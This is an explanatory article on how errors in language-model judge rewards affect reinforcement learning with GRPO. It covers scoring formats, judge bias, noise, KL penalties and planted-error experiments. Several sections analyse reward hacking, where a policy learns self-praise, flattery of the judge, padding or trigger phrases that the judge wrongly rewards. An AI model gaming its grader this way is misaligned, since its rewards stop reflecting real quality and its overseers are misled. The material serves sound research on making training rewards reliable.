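# How rewards from language-model judges behave as reinforcement learning scales up

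## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a language model, an attempt is an answer to a prompt, which the model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. Developers apply this training to models that have already learned to write by imitating text. They call the model being trained the policy and the score its reward.

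For some tasks a program can compute the reward, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running the policy's code against a set of tests. Researchers call such a reward verifiable. But much of what people ask of language models, such as medical advice or an essay, can't be checked this way. For these tasks developers increasingly have another language model, the judge (sometimes called a verifier or a grader), read and grade each answer. This is cheap and works for almost any task, but judges make mistakes, and a training run feeds those mistakes back into the policy over hundreds or thousands of updates. Results so far are mixed on whether the mistakes matter more or less as runs get longer and models get bigger.

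Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a typical example of the loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It generated 16 answers to each medical or science question, with enough randomness that the answers differed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them. An algorithm then adjusted the policy's weights to make the better-graded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the updated policy answered the next batch of questions. Because the policy produces its own training data, the answers judged late in a run may differ greatly from the early ones.

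Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write the aim in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $r$ is the reward. The expression has no term for the answer's actual quality, so training raises $r$, including any part of it that comes from the judge's errors.

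A program that checks maths uses only the final answer, which it extracts from a box at the end of the text. It can make mistakes, such as rejecting a right answer in an unfamiliar notation, but persuasive prose doesn't affect it. A language-model judge takes in the whole text, so a remark about how good the answer is can change the grade. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it kept learned reward models (networks trained to output a score) out of its reasoning training because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in a later training stage.

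### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge reward is a score for one answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judges give a whole number from 0 to 9. Gunjal and colleagues used a 1-to-10 scale as a baseline, and in one variant also gave the judge a reference answer to compare with the policy's answer. Whole-number scores leave many answers tied. To get a finer signal, Liu and colleagues used the expected value of the score, weighting each of the ten numbers by the probability the judge gave it. For example, if a judge puts probability 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

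A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. To turn such verdicts into a number for each answer, Liu and colleagues compared every answer with all the others to the same prompt and used the share it beat:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. Four answers with a clear order get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These rewards average one half however good or bad the answers are, so the average reward stays flat even if the policy improves enormously. To see any progress, the researchers had to pit the policy against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Comparisons are also expensive. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 comparisons, and 16 answers need 120; with the same hardware, training took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long. A cheaper arrangement, which *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural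 Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its baselines, compares each answer once with a high-quality reference answer. The catch is that a weak policy may lose every one of those comparisons, and then the verdicts no longer tell its answers apart.

Comparisons are worth using because judges seem to be better at comparing items than at scoring them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges against a known reward and found both more accurate when comparing. The stronger judge gained more, partly because its scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, with 731 items receiving a 9 and 274 receiving a 0. Half of the pairs that its scores should have separated were tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked items directly.

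The third form is the rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight makes prompts with long and short rubrics comparable. Their rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria, with a weight of 1.0 for essential ones, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Plesner and colleagues also allow negative weights, for faults, and divide by the positive weights alone, so a perfect answer earns 1 and a really bad one can fall below zero.

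A verifiable reward fits the same formula as a rubric with a single criterion, which a program checks. For rubric rewards, a model does the marking instead. *Autorubric* (2026) calls these rewards "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". Anyone can read which criteria an answer failed, but no program can confirm that the judge marked them correctly.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the weighted sum also loses information, because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. With the weights above, a rubric with one criterion of each kind has a total weight of 2.9. An answer that contains the essential fact and avoids the pitfall, but misses everything else, gets 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that lacks the essential fact but meets the other three criteria gets the same reward, so training treats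 the two as equally good. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire rubric and asking for one overall score, which avoids the fixed sum but lets the judge decide how much each criterion counts.

All these kinds of judge reward descend from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic researchers gave a model two answers to a harmful prompt and a written principle, and had it choose the better answer. They trained a separate preference model on these choices and used only its scores to reward the policy. A variant in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) dropped the preference model and took the reward directly from an off-the-shelf language model during training. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) split the verdict into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains judgmental language about the user's request, and used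 the grader's probabilities in the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) made the propositions specific to each prompt, and this kind of training is now common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates 19 methods, including the older ones. Eight of them train with the GRPO algorithm, and a ninth extends it.

### Why only differences within a group count

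GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and treats an answer as good if it beats the prediction. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each against the group's own average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

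$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $r_i$ is its reward, while $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All tokens of an answer share the same advantage, so if an answer scores well because of a sound diagnosis and ends with a line praising itself, training reinforces both. To limit how much the model changes, GRPO clips the effect of any single update, and most versions of the formula subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

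In this example, four answers, A to D, have true qualities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The table shows their advantages under an accurate judge, a judge that adds 0.2 to every score, and a judge that adds 0.3 only to the score of D, the worst answer.

| Answer | True quality | Advantage, accurate judge | Advantage, 0.2 added to all | Reward, 0.3 added to D only | Advantage, 0.3 added to D only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
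| A | 0.6 | +1.34 | +1.34 | 0.6 | +0.90 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.51 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 0.6 | +0.90 |

The generous judge adds 0.2 to every score, but the policy learns exactly what it would from an accurate judge, because the formula subtracts the mean. Halving every score would also change nothing, since the standard deviation halves too. The judge that misgrades only D does more harm, even though its other three scores are right. D, the worst answer, now ties with the best, and its inflated score raises the mean above B's score, so the policy learns to avoid B even though B is better than average.

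The effect of D's extra 0.3 on training depends on why D got it. If it was luck, some other answer will be lucky in the next group, and over many groups the pushes largely cancel. A wrong verdict that depends on nothing in the answer beyond its true quality is a random error. But if D got the bonus for a confident closing sentence, every group that contains such a sentence pushes the policy the same way, and the policy may learn to write one every time. A wrong verdict tied to a property of the prompt or the answer is a systematic error.

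Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the judge's small errors most when the answers hardly differ in quality. Suppose four equally good answers all deserve 0.50, but the judge gives one of them 0.52. That answer's advantage is +1.73, higher than that of the best answer in the table, because the division rescales every set of scores to the same spread.

When all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks the share of answer pairs with tied rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are tied. In its example of eight answers, six get 0.8 and the other two get 0.6 and 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the group still provides some signal.

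### Consistency, bias and agreement

Consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given the same answer again. Zhang and colleagues measure it by asking the judge five times under identical settings. They also reword the instruction to be strict, neutral or lenient and count how often all three versions produce the same verdict. Consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues ran their judges at 0.7 during policy training, so the verdicts included some random error.

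Bias is a systematic preference for a feature unrelated to quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three kinds that researchers still test for: favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. The data were too limited to establish whether judges favour their own answers.

Agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of people, or of a stronger judge, on a fixed set of answers. The raw percentage flatters judges, since two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

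$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate to expect from chance. On MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with expert human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that a judge matching people about 85% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.48.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still useless. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer it is shown will give the same verdicts on every run, so its consistency is 100%. If the better answer comes first in five of ten pairs, this judge is right half the time and its kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the share of wins for the first position, so this judge's position bias is 0.5, the maximum. In their study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency, 0.992 out of 1, but also a position bias of 0.192. Each pair was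 shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position 50% of the time, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time.

Evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost none in any of their 21 judges, with the correlation between verdicts and differences in length staying below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of its five judges clearly favoured the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. The test with expanded answers seems more relevant to training, because a policy can keep padding its answers if that raises its reward.

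A judge's agreement with the correct scores doesn't reliably show whether it is safe to train on. In the table of four answers, the judge that adds 0.2 to every score has very low agreement and the judge that misgrades D has fairly high agreement, yet only the first is safe to train on. Plesner and colleagues note the same problem with rubrics, where the usual agreement figures count verdicts on single criteria, while GRPO responds to weighted sums compared within a group.

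The training judge's scores can't reveal reward hacking, because they rise whether the policy is exploiting the judge or improving. Researchers therefore add a reference judge, a stronger model or a panel of models that grades the policy but never supplies its reward, and check whether its scores follow those of the training judge. Papers often call the reference judge "gold", which overstates its reliability. Plesner and colleagues treat theirs as imperfect stand-ins for an unavailable oracle, and warn that judges can share biases.

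### What grows when training scales up

"Scaling" can refer to at least six different quantities here, and a finding about one need not carry over to the others.

The number of training steps is the most obvious. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps with judge rewards, which took about 120 hours. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with verifiable rewards, ran for 10,400. Steps are only loosely related to how far the policy has moved from its starting model, and researchers measure that distance separately, as a KL divergence:

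$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The distance between the policy and the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is zero at first and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have written. With a higher learning rate, the policy covers the same distance in fewer steps, which is one reason the best-known fitted law of overoptimisation uses distance rather than steps. The penalty that GRPO places on this distance has shrunk over the years. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues set the coefficient to zero by default because they saw no benefit from the penalty.

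Developers can use a larger model as the judge or let the same model think for longer before it gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues tried both. They used judges ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Reasoning takes a lot of compute when every answer needs a grade, and hosting their reasoning judges took as many GPU nodes as training the policy.

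Developers can also collect several verdicts per answer. Bai and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy from sampling five chains of reasoning and averaging the resulting probabilities. Averaging $n$ independent verdicts shrinks random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but it does not reduce a consistent bias, such as one towards answers that praise themselves. Position bias is a partial exception, because shuffling the order turns a systematic error into one that averages out. DeepSeek did this when it collected preferences for its reward model, querying the judge four times per pair with the order randomised. More comparisons may also help by ranking the answers more finely. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared judging answers singly, in pairs and in threes. Policies kept improving with more judgments on hard prompts, while on other prompts the gains mostly stopped at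 pairs.

The policy can grow too. A larger policy starts with better answers but may also be quicker to find whatever the judge wrongly rewards, so it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. The direct evidence comes from small models. Plesner and colleagues trained policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used three policies with between 4 and 8 billion.

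## What theory predicts about errors in the reward

To separate systematic errors from random ones, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$s(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality. The bias $b$ depends on features of the answer, such as self-praise, and is the same every time the judge sees that answer. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and takes a new value with every verdict. Reward hacking then means that the average of $b$ over the policy's answers rises while the average of $q$ stalls or falls.

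In this sum, averaging reduces only the noise. If the judge grades the same answer $k$ times, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each verdict, the average score is

$$\bar{s}=q+b+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i,\qquad \text{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Real verdicts often share their errors, and then averaging achieves less. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of $\rho$ in its errors, $k$ verdicts are worth only

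$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a formula that Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, takes from survey statistics. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cite a panel of nine frontier judges that carried about as much information as two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. The part of the error that all the judges share behaves like a bias.

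Averaging verdicts also makes the policy learn both real quality and the judge's bias faster in GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the answers in a group differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.2. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so an answer that is 0.1 better than average gets an average advantage of about 0.45. An answer of average quality that gains 0.1 by praising itself gets the same. Averaging sixteen verdicts per answer cuts the noise to 0.05, and both advantages double to about 0.89.

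### Right-or-wrong rewards

The additive model suits graded scores. When the verdict is simply right or wrong, an error can only raise the reward of a wrong answer or lower that of a right one, so it makes more sense to count two error rates. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts (false positives) and FN the share of right answers that it rejects (false negatives). A right answer earns an average reward of $1-\text{FN}$ and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

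$$J=1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flips a coin or accepts everything. If it is negative, the checker prefers wrong answers.

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $a$, the average reward is $\text{FP}+Ja$. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves right answers with an average of $J(1-a)$ and wrong answers with $-Ja$. A perfect checker would have given $1-a$ and $-a$, so the result is the correct signal multiplied by $J$, with no separate term for the false-positive rate. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$.

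Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into a law of motion. They follow the probability $p$ that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice. It enters once because a group has to contain both right and wrong answers before there is anything to compare, and again because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's weights change. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy only drifts at random, and below zero wrong answers take over.

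Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow training but do not change where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive. They estimate that a checker with $J=0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. In their runs with randomly flipped test results, training reversed direction around $J=0$, but the runs, at 1,410 steps, were too short to confirm that noisy and clean training end in the same place.

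The result depends on strong assumptions. The checker must accept all wrong answers at the same rate and reject all right answers at the same rate. The policy must already answer the prompt correctly some of the time, since training can't amplify an answer that the policy never samples. The derivation also assumes very small steps and very large groups, treats each prompt separately, and at first leaves out the KL penalty.

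Errors are probably not independent of each other either. Xin checked rule-based verifiers on 24,998 groups of eight maths answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group, so eight answers give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may arise only because hard prompts produce more errors. It is also less harmful to the direction of training than it might seem, because if a checker wrongly rejects all eight answers, the policy learns nothing from that prompt rather than something false.

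### Two checkers on the same maths problems

Gupta and Joshi quote error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The last two columns of the table show $J/\sigma$, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers, for a prompt the policy gets right half the time and for one it gets right one time in ten.

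| Checker | FP | FN | $J$ | Gap, half right | Gap, one in ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Both values of $J$ are well above zero, so the theory predicts that a policy will improve with either checker, but more slowly with the language model. Late in training, when few wrong answers are left, the law of motion implies that a policy trained with the language model needs a little over twice as many steps to reach the same error rate.

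The difference is larger on hard prompts. When one answer in ten is right, about 78% of the answers the language model rewards are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because a right answer is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, but the signal is a third as strong as with the rule-based checker.

$J$ alone therefore doesn't determine the speed. A checker that rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has $J=0.3$, and so does one that accepts 70% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones. For a policy that is right 13% of the time, the gap is 1.55 with the first checker and 0.68 with the second. The gap is smaller with the second because most wrong answers also earn a reward, so the rare right answers stand out less. Rad and colleagues also found false positives more harmful than false negatives at this value of $J$.

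The bigger limitation is that these rates are averages over a fixed set of answers, so they can't be used to tell whether the 33.6% of wrong answers that were accepted had anything in common.

### When the policy can change the error rate

If errors in the reward are random, the false positive and false negative rates stay constant however the policy changes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that both rates can change during training when the errors are systematic.

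Suppose a hypothetical verifier starts with the same error rates as the language model in the table, but accepts 95% of all answers that begin with a certain phrase, whether they are right or wrong. At the start of training, 5% of wrong answers begin this way, and the verifier accepts 30.4% of the other wrong answers. Its overall false-positive rate is therefore 33.6%, and $J$ is 0.502. But answers with the phrase receive more reward on average than right answers without it. As the policy adopts the phrase, the false-positive rate rises towards 95% and the false-negative rate falls towards 5%, so $J$ falls to zero and right answers no longer receive more reward than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' equation allows error rates to change over time, but it has no term for the policy's effect on them.

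Systematic false negatives should be less dangerous than systematic false positives. If a checker rejects right answers in one format, right answers in another format still earn the highest reward, and the policy can learn to switch. With a false positive, the policy can earn the highest reward without a right answer. Egashira and colleagues note exceptions, such as a checker that rejects every answer in one subject. The policy can't avoid that error, so it learns nothing in that subject.

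They propose two quantities for predicting what a systematic false positive will do. One is how often the policy already shows the feature that triggers it. The other is the feature's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the feature would have under a perfect judge:

$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y_i\in S}A^*(y_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of answers with the feature and $A^*$ the advantage computed from true rewards. In the earlier example of four answers, if A and C had the feature, its conditional advantage would be the average of +1.34 and −0.45, or about +0.45. A positive value means that the correct part of the reward helps the feature to spread. If the value is negative, the correct part works against the feature, but should the feature win anyway, the policy has learned something that makes its answers worse.

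But some fixed errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that mediocre answers with middling rewards can attract probability and delay progress for arbitrarily long. A judge that grades such answers too harshly can therefore speed up progress towards good ones. This is another reason to be careful with agreement figures, which count such errors against the judge.

### How a small bias grows

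How far a systematic error can carry the policy depends on how tightly training ties the policy to its starting model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the policy that does so has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs. The starting model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence. The form is the same for preference rewards and for rewards from a program, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

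Now let answers with some feature earn a bonus $b$, and let them be otherwise no better or worse than answers without it. In the formula, every answer with the feature gains an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. Adding up the probabilities of answers with and without the feature gives

$$\frac{P^*(\text{feature})}{P^*(\text{no feature})}=e^{b/\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{feature})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{no feature})}$$

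If a habit earns a bonus of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, training at $\beta=0.05$ multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7, so a habit found in 1% of the starting model's answers rises to about 7%. At $\beta=0.01$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the same habit rises to 99.6%. *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites as an example of common practice with verifiable rewards, gives a factor of about 12. The 0.001 used for *DeepSeek-R1* gives $e^{100}$, a 44-digit number.

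GRPO can make this worse because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation before weighing them against the penalty. If that deviation stays at 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 becomes 0.5, and $\beta=0.05$ is enough to produce the factor of 22,000.

If the feature lowers the rest of the score by $c$, for example by harming quality, the factor becomes $e^{(b-c)/\beta}$, so the feature becomes rarer if $c$ is larger than $b$. This assumes that $c$ is the same for every answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general case, in which the factor is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with the feature divided by the average among answers without it. The exponential gives great weight to rare high scores, so a feature that becomes rarer under weak optimisation can become more common under strong optimisation.

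For example, suppose ordinary answers score 0.6. Answers that try to flatter the judge usually score 0.3, but one in a hundred scores 1. Light optimisation, at $\beta=0.2$, cuts the odds of flattery to less than a third of their original value. Stronger optimisation, at $\beta=0.05$, raises them to about thirty times their original value. A developer who tested this judge only under light optimisation would conclude that it discourages flattery.

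With the penalty, random errors can affect how often the final policy is right, as well as the rate of learning. Right answers earn $J$ more than wrong ones on average, so the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, instead of $e^{1/\beta}$ with a perfect checker. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and $\beta=0.1$, training with a perfect checker leads to a policy that solves it 96% of the time. With the two MATH-500 checkers, if their errors were random, the policy would solve it 89% of the time for the rule-based checker and 13% for the language model. At $\beta=0.01$ all three rates would be nearly 100%, so this loss matters mainly when the penalty is strong or successes are very rare.

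El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a matching result for GRPO itself, including its division by the standard deviation. When $0<J<1$, the policy improves on its starting model but converges to a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation. The sharp boundary at $J=0$ becomes a gradual change, and the final error rate is below the starting one for positive $J$ and above it for negative $J$.

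### Training without a penalty

Many current runs have no such penalty. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library gives a default coefficient of zero for GRPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a science and maths model without the penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit in GPU memory. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not repair the reward.

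Without the penalty, the exponential formula no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if their lead is tiny. In principle, a bonus of 0.001 for a feature leads to the same best policy as a bonus of 0.1, provided that the feature doesn't lower the score in other ways. The size of the bonus still affects how long the policy takes to reach that point, and a real run may stop long before it does.

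The law of motion from Rad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long. The same reasoning applies to any feature that splits a prompt's answers into two groups. For a share $f$ of answers with the feature, it gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{b}{\sigma}\,f^2(1-f)^2$$

While the feature is rare, the time before it starts to spread quickly is about $\sigma/(\eta\,b\,f_0)$, where $f_0$ is its initial share. Halving the bonus doubles this time, and a feature that is ten times rarer at the start takes ten times as long. If this is right, a long run will pick up biases that a short run with the same judge does not, starting with those that are large and already common in the policy's answers.

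This crude estimate treats each prompt separately, but in a real model all prompts share the same weights, so a habit that earns a higher reward on one prompt can spread to others and become common sooner. Chance also matters, because a run that grades a million answers will probably produce a one-in-a-million feature about once, and one such answer is unlikely to establish a habit. The exponential formula leaves this out because it describes the best possible policy, not the path training takes to find it.

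No complete theory covers errors that the policy learns to exploit under GRPO, a gap that Gupta and Joshi consider the largest in the field. Existing theory more closely fits a simpler procedure, in which a judge picks among several answers from a model that is not being trained. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Halder and Pehlevan, solves a simplified version of this procedure exactly. In that version, drawing more answers always helps if the judge's reward is close to the true one, but if the two are far apart, drawing more than the best number of answers can make the choice worse.

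### Why consistency cuts both ways

These results suggest that a consistent judge should speed up training, because its rewards are less noisy, but that it is also likely to be easier to exploit. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the error repeatedly raises its reward, and a consistent judge's errors are more likely to do that.

The argument has four premises. The policy responds to the average reward a feature earns over many groups. Errors that vary independently between verdicts cancel in that average, while errors tied to the feature add up. The policy must sometimes produce the feature, so that training can reinforce it. The bonus for the feature must also be larger than the amount by which the feature lowers the rest of the score. If all four hold, making a judge more consistent without making it less biased speeds up the learning of both good and bad features, as averaging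 sixteen verdicts did.

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error even if the judge makes it only some of the time. If a judge gives the 0.1 bonus for self-praise only half the time, the average bonus is 0.05. At $\beta=0.01$, this multiplies the odds of self-praise by about 150, compared with 22,000 for a consistent bonus. That is still enough to raise self-praise from 1% of answers to 60%. An erratic judge is therefore not safe, because its noise slows all other learning as much as it slows the exploitation of its biases.

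A good objection to the argument is that some errors that count as bias in the additive model average out across many answers, much as noise does. For example, a judge running at temperature 0 might always score one essay 0.2 too high because of an accident of wording, but score a close paraphrase correctly. It would pass the usual consistency tests, which have the judge score the same answer again. But the policy can learn little from this error, because it will probably never write that exact essay again, and the next essay will contain a different accident.

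The objection is weaker when answers repeat, for instance because they are short or the run goes over a small set of prompts many times. The policy can then memorise the particular answers that the judge overrates, but it may not pick up a general habit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors of this sort in coding tasks, where a given task's tests accept certain wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged.

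An error is learnable, then, if it recurs across different answers that share a feature. An informative test is to compare scores for many pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, as the test with expanded answers did for length. Asking the judge the same question five times or rewording its instructions doesn't measure this recurrence. But researchers have to guess the feature in advance, and a policy in training may find one that nobody thought to test.

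## Experiments that plant a known error in the reward

It is hard to study how a policy learns an ordinary judge's errors because nobody has a complete list of the judge's biases, and on open-ended tasks nobody knows what score an answer should have received. Several groups have therefore planted the error themselves. They start from a reward they trust, such as an exact answer check, corrupt it in one known way and train the policy on the corrupted version. They also track the original reward during training but don't use it to update the policy. If the corrupted reward rises while the original one stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the planted error. A control run trained on the original reward shows how much the error reduced performance.

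No program can supply the trusted reward for essays or medical advice, so researchers start from an unmodified judge. Its reward is clean only in the sense that it lacks the planted error, and it still has all the judge's original faults.

### Random flips

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, with four answers per question. They flipped the reward on randomly chosen questions, so that every right answer earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. Without flips, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions flipped, it still peaked at 72.02%. With 50% flipped, the reward carried no information about correctness, and training collapsed.

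Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why a policy can survive so much noise. Under GRPO, flipping a whole group turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of each advantage and leaves its size alone. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A']=(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At $p=0.4$, the factor $1-2p$ shrinks the average update to a fifth of its normal size but leaves its direction unchanged. This factor equals $J$ from the previous section when both error rates are $p$. Lv and colleagues used PPO, so the formula only approximates their runs. Updates this small should make training much slower, yet their run with 40% flips also converged quickly. They suggest that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them does limited harm.

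Noisy rewards hurt other models more. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from clean rewards, and Lv and colleagues say it tolerated noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They also report that El Mansouri and colleagues, who flipped each answer's reward independently, saw losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training set-up, which left out GRPO's clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.

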